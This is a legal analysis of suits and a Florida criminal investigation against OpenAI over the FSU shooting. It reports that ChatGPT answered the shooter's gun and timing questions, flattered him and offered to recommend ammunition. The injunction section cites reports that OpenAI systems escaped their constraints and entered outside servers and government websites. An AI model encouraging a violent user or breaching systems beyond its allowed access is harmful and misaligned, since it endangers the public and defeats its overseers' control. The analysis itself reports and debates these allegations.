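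This is convincing for each question by itself, but less so for everything Ikner asked on the morning of the shooting taken together. A frightened student might ask some of those questions but would have little reason to ask them all.

Under *Braun*, a lot may depend on what a judge counts as the "face" of the speech. The answer about the student union looks harmless on its own, but much less so when read with everything Ikner had typed earlier that day. No court has had to decide this about a magazine, because a magazine has no record of a reader's earlier questions.

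OpenAI's best reply is that if it had to pay damages for answering Ikner, it would have a strong incentive to refuse hunters, crime writers and worried students as well. Judges call this a chilling effect, and it is a large part of why publishers usually win. Joshi can answer that ChatGPT needed to refuse only a user whose earlier questions pointed to an attack, and could have gone on explaining safety catches to everybody else. But the First Amendment risk grows if nobody can say in advance which combinations of questions should lead to a refusal.

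OpenAI has a good chance of avoiding liability for the factual answers taken alone. Its position is weaker if Joshi can show that the company had a workable way to recognise the whole sequence and carelessly failed to use it.

### What does Section 230 cover?

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court had treated an online service as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Lawmakers worried that websites would stop removing bad posts if doing so made them responsible for the rest. Under the section, a service cannot "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

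An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the user is the provider and Section 230 normally protects Facebook. But a company can also provide its own content on a service it runs. Section 230 protects a newspaper's website from liability for readers' comments, for example, but not for its reporters' articles.

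Section 230's protection is very strong where it applies. In *Doe v. America Online* (2001), a mother said that AOL had ignored complaints about a man who used its chat rooms to sell sexual images of her eleven-year-old son. The Florida Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim.

Joshi's lawyers therefore try to rule the defence out in advance. They argue in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* that ChatGPT communicates directly with its users and performs tasks involving reasoning and analysis, unlike a "passive repository" of other people's posts. They also argue that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it trains the chatbot on.

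The argument about direct communication is the better one, but Section 230 protection depends on who created the information, not on whether the service is "passive". The law protects plenty of services that actively sort, recommend and delete posts. The training argument is weaker because OpenAI could point out that other people wrote most of the text language models learn from. Joshi's lawyers would do better to argue that OpenAI created the answers, regardless of where the training data came from.

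They also repeatedly call the law "§ 203", which is a section in the same part of the US Code about communications carriers' lists of charges. They quote the correct text and get the number right once, so the mistake shouldn't affect the case.

### Is ChatGPT's text "provided by another"?

Most people who have considered the question think Section 230 would not protect an AI company from liability for its chatbot's words. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, agrees, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI writing "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so falls outside the law. Neither Cox's view nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court, but both support the same conclusion as the definition. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that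 Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI "is the publisher of ChatGPT output". But a publisher can still be protected if someone else provided the content, so it matters more that OpenAI's system produced it.

The best argument on the other side is that a language model is a tool that responds to one person's request by rearranging what other people have written. Courts have often protected "neutral tools", such as search engines that show short extracts from websites. The law firm Crowell & Moring makes a case for protecting generative AI in *The pipe not the posts*, citing *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate users' posts.

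Moderating posts is different from writing them, though. The same law firm acknowledges that courts have been less generous to platforms when their AI changes the content itself. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a judge considered advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped produce. According to the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, the decision suggests that Section 230 may not protect a platform from liability for such material. Those advertisements at least began with an outside advertiser, whereas Ikner supplied only questions.

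Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects the argument that a chatbot only rearranges other people's words. It says that all human writing rearranges words and patterns the writer has met before, and that this does not make other people its authors. It adds that the rearranging argument should fail when a chatbot invents a falsehood that never existed anywhere else. That last point is less useful to Joshi than to a libel plaintiff, because OpenAI says the facts ChatGPT gave Ikner were already public and so can at least claim that they came from other people.

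Even so, a journalist who takes facts from public sources is responsible for the article. Some of ChatGPT's messages had no outside source, such as its offer to recommend a gun or ammunition after asking what Ikner was planning. That offer would be hard to describe as information provided by someone else.

Section 230 more plausibly applies to the claim about human review. Ikner, rather than OpenAI, wrote the messages that Joshi says the company should have noticed and acted on. The mother in *Doe v. America Online* made a fairly similar claim about the man in the chat rooms. Joshi can respond that OpenAI never published Ikner's messages to anyone, so she isn't treating it as their publisher. She can also cite *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), in which a federal appeals court in California let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims.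 However, that website allegedly already knew about the men, and no one has shown that OpenAI knew about Ikner.

### Would OpenAI want to use Section 230?

OpenAI's two defences are in tension. Its free-speech argument is strongest if ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own speech, but Section 230 covers only content that someone else provides. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court used this tension against TikTok, which had recommended videos of a choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl who then died. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, as *Moody* suggested, Section 230 does not protect them. OpenAI can partly avoid this problem by relying on its users' right to receive information, because that argument doesn't require it to say who is speaking.

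Joshi has a milder version of the same problem. Her lawyers' Section 230 argument depends on ChatGPT being an active communicator, which makes it harder to argue that its answers aren't speech. She can avoid this problem by accepting that the answers are speech and arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect them in this case.

OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 in *Walters* but relied on ordinary libel rules instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that it did so because a company with other ways to win has little to gain by risking a bad precedent. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, however, OpenAI did argue that Section 230 blocked the family's claims, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, a summary on a news aggregator. No reports show that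 it has made this argument against Joshi. Conway's ruling offers no guidance on this question because she did not address Section 230, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes.

### What if a defence succeeds only in part?

The judge can rule on each defence claim by claim. He could dismiss the claims about what ChatGPT told Ikner and keep those about how OpenAI designed and monitored the chatbot. The table roughly estimates how each defence might fare against Joshi's main allegations.

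| Allegation | First Amendment defence | Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered questions about guns, news coverage and the union | Strong | Weak |
| ChatGPT flattered and encouraged Ikner | Fairly strong, on the messages published so far | Weak |
| OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking | Uncertain | Weak |
| OpenAI had no reliable way of passing dangerous chats to a person | Weak | Uncertain |
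| OpenAI did not warn the public about ChatGPT's dangers | Weak | Weak |

Follow-up questions are hard to classify as design or expression because they are both a software feature and text. Goldman thinks the distinction is "illusory". He argues that a developer's design choices are themselves expression, and that nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what it communicates. He has a point about filters and flattery, where the alleged defect is that ChatGPT produced the wrong words. His argument is weaker for human review, which need not change any of ChatGPT's answers.

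A partial win for OpenAI would hurt Joshi's case most on causation. She could no longer base liability on ChatGPT's answer about the student union, and would have to rely mainly on showing that human review could have stopped Ikner in time. The defective-design count would also be at risk if it depended on ChatGPT's words. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not hold publishers liable for libel without proof of fault, and OpenAI could argue that the same rule should bar strict liability for ChatGPT's answers.

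Even if the judge ruled that OpenAI was not liable for ChatGPT's answers, Joshi could still use Ikner's messages as evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment allows courts to use a person's words to prove motive or intent. A jury could therefore read what Ikner typed to decide whether OpenAI should have noticed him.

The judge could also follow Conway and put off the free-speech question until there is more evidence. TLPC argued for waiting in *Garcia*, saying that nobody can decide whether a model's output is expressive without facts about how the model works. Waiting would be much worse for OpenAI than a partial win on the motion, because Joshi could then seek OpenAI's internal records on every claim that survived the company's other arguments.

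## What other proceedings has the shooting brought against OpenAI?

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and sued the company in June. Three survivors of the shooting have also filed their own suits. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff, or of a ruling on whether the company is liable for the shooting.

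### The criminal investigation

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier announced an investigation into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, soon after the first press report on the chat logs. He said OpenAI's activities had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). His office would not say whether the investigation was criminal or civil. WLRN reported that the office also planned to look into child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of suicide.

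On 21 April Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that state prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs and opened a criminal investigation. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). He was considering whether OpenAI itself could be criminally liable, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

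OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible. She said OpenAI had shared information with the police on its own initiative and was still cooperating (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She also said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were available elsewhere, a point the company later repeated about Joshi's suit.

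Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. The subpoena covers 1 March 2024, the month of Ikner's earliest known messages, through 17 April 2026, and OpenAI must give the date of every change. These documents should show what the company's reviewers were supposed to do in April 2025, which OpenAI has not made public. Prosecutors also want to know who ran OpenAI and who worked on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting.

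The published list does not include OpenAI's internal records on Ikner's account, such as any alert its software raised. Prosecutors may already have those records or ask for them later. They would need records like these because a criminal case would depend heavily on what people at OpenAI knew.

### Could OpenAI be guilty of helping Ikner?

In Florida, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a "principal", as guilty as the person who carries it out. Uthmeier's office explained this when it announced the investigation, but did not mention that the helper must also have intended the crime. In *Staten v. State* (1988), a case about a getaway driver, the Florida Supreme Court said that a principal must intend the crime to happen and do something to help, so a taxi driver who unknowingly takes a robber to a bank is not guilty of robbery.

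On the public evidence, OpenAI is much more like the taxi driver. A company has no mind, so prosecutors usually have to prove the intent of someone who worked for it. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI had heard of Ikner before the shooting, let alone wanted him to kill people. Some federal courts have treated the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's knowledge. Even if a Florida court did the same, knowing about a danger is different from intending a murder.

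Uthmeier's comparison with a person is also doubtful. A gun-shop clerk who explained a safety catch to Ikner would have committed no crime unless he meant to help with a shooting. A friend who had heard all of Ikner's questions that morning and kept answering would be at greater risk of conviction, because a jury can infer intent from the circumstances. But the jury would still have to find that the friend intended the shooting, not just that he was reckless.

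Manslaughter may be a more realistic charge. In Florida it includes causing a death through "culpable negligence", which means extreme recklessness and does not require intent to kill. Florida prosecutors tried something similar in 1999, when they charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people. The case ended two years later, when the company pleaded no contest to a single charge of mishandling hazardous waste and agreed to donate $500,000.

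A manslaughter case against OpenAI would probably be harder than the case against SabreTech. SabreTech's workers handled the dangerous cargo themselves, whereas prosecutors say that Ikner killed both victims deliberately. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI's recklessness also caused the deaths.

The criminal investigation was still going on when Uthmeier announced his civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Uthmeier, whom Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed, was also running for election that November. This is a reason to give more weight to what prosecutors eventually file than to what he says at news conferences, though it doesn't make the investigation baseless.

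### Florida's civil suit

On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier's office sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County, Florida. The ten counts include gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Four allege violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it knew otherwise, and that it collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

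The shooting takes up only about seven of the more than 250 numbered paragraphs in Florida's *Complaint*. The state also blames ChatGPT for other deaths, including the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. It alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT invents court cases, gives bad tax advice and damages students' ability to think.

Prosecutors in Uthmeier's office had already reviewed the chat logs, but the state's footnotes about Ikner's conversations all cite Joshi's complaint. The state's lawyers also write that ChatGPT explained how to use the Glock "minutes before" the attack, which seems to be a mistake. According to press accounts, Ikner's question at 11:54 was about the shotgun.

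Uthmeier said OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program", according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). The state wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation of the consumer-protection law. It also wants an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

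The size of the penalty would depend on how the judge counted violations. The state alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. If the judge counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. The state puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so the company could afford that, and a court order to change ChatGPT might matter more to it.

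### The dispute over which court should hear the state's case

OpenAI moved the state's suit to federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The company argued that the suit raised federal questions because the state had cited a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). The state replied that it was suing only under Florida law and had mentioned the federal act to help show that OpenAI's practices were unfair. Its lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

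The federal court sent Florida's suit back to state court in September because it lacked jurisdiction over the state-law claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The dispute over jurisdiction took up most of the summer. Federal law generally does not allow a company to appeal this kind of order.

### The motion for an injunction

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) also describes a ban on building new models without independent guardrails, though the headline *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker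 and Lotz, 2026) suggests a complete ban.

The motion has little to do with Ikner. In *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, Sutton (2026) reports that Uthmeier cited recent incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and entered other organisations' servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. These incidents could support the claim that OpenAI cannot reliably control its models, but they show little about how ChatGPT answered a student's questions more than a year earlier.

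To get the injunction, the state must persuade the judge that it is likely to win the case and that the order would serve the public interest. A ban on minors using ChatGPT in Florida would be a fairly ordinary consumer-protection order, but it would be much more unusual for a county judge to control how a California company develops models for the whole world. OpenAI could argue that this exceeds Florida's authority. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, still listed the motion as "under deliberation" in November, and there was no public report of a ruling by early December.

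### The survivors' suits

Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall both sued in federal court in Tallahassee on 14 July 2026. Their complaints are nearly identical apart from the names. Askins's lawyers are from Morgan & Morgan, one of the largest personal-injury firms in the country.

Reese Gourley, an FSU student from Pennsylvania who was shot in the attack, sued in August. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that she named OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, and seeks compensation for her injuries and punitive damages. DeBois (2026) reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* that her case is also in Tallahassee's federal court.

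| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi | 10 May | Eleven OpenAI companies and Ikner | Federal, Tallahassee |
| State of Florida | 1 June | Five OpenAI companies and Altman | State, Highlands County |
| Askins | 14 July | Six OpenAI companies and Altman | Federal, Tallahassee |
| Mall | 14 July | Six OpenAI companies and Altman | Federal, Tallahassee |
| Gourley | August | OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates | Federal, Tallahassee |

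The family of Robert Morales, the other man killed, does not appear to have sued OpenAI. Florida normally allows two years for a wrongful-death suit, so the family probably has until April 2027.

**Why Askins and Mall did not sue Ikner.** Askins, Mall and Ikner are all citizens of Florida. Suing him would have put Florida citizens on both sides and kept the women's cases out of federal court. Joshi, who is suing as the representative of a man from South Carolina, does not have this problem. Leaving Ikner out may not cost Askins and Mall much, because he probably couldn't pay a large award.

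The other plaintiffs face the same uncertainty as Joshi about who owns OpenAI's limited liability companies. Their lawyers at least address it by saying they believe none of the owners is a Florida citizen. The federal appeals court that covers Florida usually wants plaintiffs to identify the owners, so a judge may not accept that statement.

Askins and Mall accuse Altman of personally overriding safety concerns. Their main examples are his statements to colleagues about safety approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Both models came before GPT-4o, which Ikner most likely used, so the examples are some evidence of Altman's habits but little evidence about this case.

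Altman can also argue that a Florida court has no power over him. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue the Texas-based head of the company that ran 7-Eleven over an attack at one of its Florida stores, because he had acted only as a company officer outside the state. Joshi avoided this argument by not suing Altman.

Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* includes a count of aiding and abetting, which Joshi's complaint does not. It alleges that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of Ikner's plan from the chat logs or was deliberately blind to it. This seems to be the hardest of Askins's seven counts to prove, because Ikner never stated a plan in the published messages and a judge would have to treat text stored on OpenAI's computers as something the company actually knew.

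OpenAI can cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's content. The Court was interpreting a federal anti-terrorism law, but it relied on general principles of aiding and abetting. It required evidence that the companies had consciously taken part in the wrongdoing. Askins can answer that those platforms treated the group like any other user, whereas ChatGPT wrote its answers for Ikner.

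Her lawyers also say that without ChatGPT, Ikner would have been "wholly incapable" of identifying the guns and using their safety mechanisms. This is hard to believe, since the guns belonged to his stepmother and he had taken part in training programmes at the sheriff's office. But if the count survives, it would strengthen the argument that the case is based on an intentional wrong, which could make OpenAI pay the whole award.

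Askins and Mall argue that OpenAI took on a duty to protect the public by monitoring conversations and choosing which ones to report, a theory known as negligent undertaking. This is a better basis for a duty than the charter Joshi's lawyers cite, but proving reliance or increased danger remains a problem.

### Do the other complaints add evidence?

Askins's lawyers allege that until early 2024, ChatGPT refused to discuss certain dangerous subjects, and that OpenAI began to relax these refusals in May 2024 when it published its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. They do not say that the older version would have refused Ikner's questions, but if it would have, Joshi could point to a safer design that OpenAI had already used.

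They also quote Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control. Leike resigned days after the company released GPT-4o in May 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement is better evidence of internal concern than the unsourced warnings in Joshi's complaint, although he was describing the company's general priorities, not how ChatGPT responded to violent users.

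Citing a *Wall Street Journal* podcast, Askins's lawyers allege that in the summer after the FSU shooting, OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases of users talking about extreme violence or mass shootings, and senior leaders decided not to report most of them. One of those users later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's leaders were reluctant to call the police even after the FSU shooting, but it would not prove that anyone reviewed Ikner's account before he attacked.

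Some of the apparent agreement between the complaints comes from their borrowing from one another. The state's complaint borrows from Joshi's, and Askins's lawyers rely on the state's for an email by Leike, so an allegation that appears in all three may have only one source. Askins's lawyers also cite Uthmeier's remark about murder charges to support punitive damages, but the remark is an opinion rather than evidence.

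### Have the cases been joined?

No public report by early December indicated that the court had combined the four federal cases or assigned them to one judge. The initials in Joshi's original case number match Judge Mark Walker's, those on Askins's complaint match Judge Robert Hinkle's, and those on Mall's complaint match Judge Allen Winsor's. Joshi's and Mall's cases appear to have started with the same magistrate judge, Michael Frank.

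Federal judges can combine cases that share a question of law or fact, either entirely or only for discovery. Combining them only for discovery seems sensible here, because all four plaintiffs need the same chat logs, company policies and witnesses, but their injuries are different and only Joshi is suing Ikner.

### How could these proceedings affect Joshi's case?

Joshi could benefit from the criminal investigation even if it never leads to charges. Florida's public-records law generally keeps documents from an active investigation secret, but if her case reaches discovery, she can ask OpenAI directly for the policies it gave prosecutors. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that they are too hard to find, because it has already produced them.

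Ikner's trial could also help Joshi. Tampa Bay 28 reported that prosecutors expected ChatGPT evidence to feature in it. If they show the jury the original messages with timestamps, that could settle when he asked about the student union.

OpenAI could ask the judge to pause Joshi's case until the criminal investigation ends, but it has not publicly done so. A corporation cannot refuse to produce evidence because it might incriminate itself, but individual employees can refuse to testify if their answers might incriminate them. Judges are usually less willing to pause a civil case before prosecutors have charged anyone, so OpenAI would have a stronger argument if Uthmeier brought charges.

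If the cases stay with different judges, one could decide that ChatGPT is a product and another could dismiss a nearly identical claim. Neither ruling would bind the other judge. The federal appeals court could resolve the disagreement, but probably not for a year or more. A state appeals court might get involved sooner, because Florida allows an immediate appeal when a judge grants or refuses an injunction. That appeal might not help much with Joshi's product claims, though, because the injunction motion concerns future models and minors.

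Each new suit gives OpenAI more reason to settle, because it adds legal costs and gives another plaintiff a chance to obtain embarrassing documents. If OpenAI lost to one survivor, that would not automatically decide Joshi's case, because Florida courts generally let only the same parties rely on an earlier finding. But OpenAI would learn from it what a Tallahassee jury might do.

Joshi, Askins, Mall and Gourley are all seeking punitive damages, but the first to win them could prevent the others from getting any. Florida generally does not allow a second punitive award against a defendant for the same course of conduct, unless a judge finds that the first was far too small. This gives each plaintiff a reason to go to trial early, or to settle before someone else does.

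Uthmeier cannot settle Joshi's claim for her, and penalties paid to the state would not go to her family. But the state is asking the court to order changes to ChatGPT and Joshi is not, so the state's suit may be more likely than hers to lead to them.
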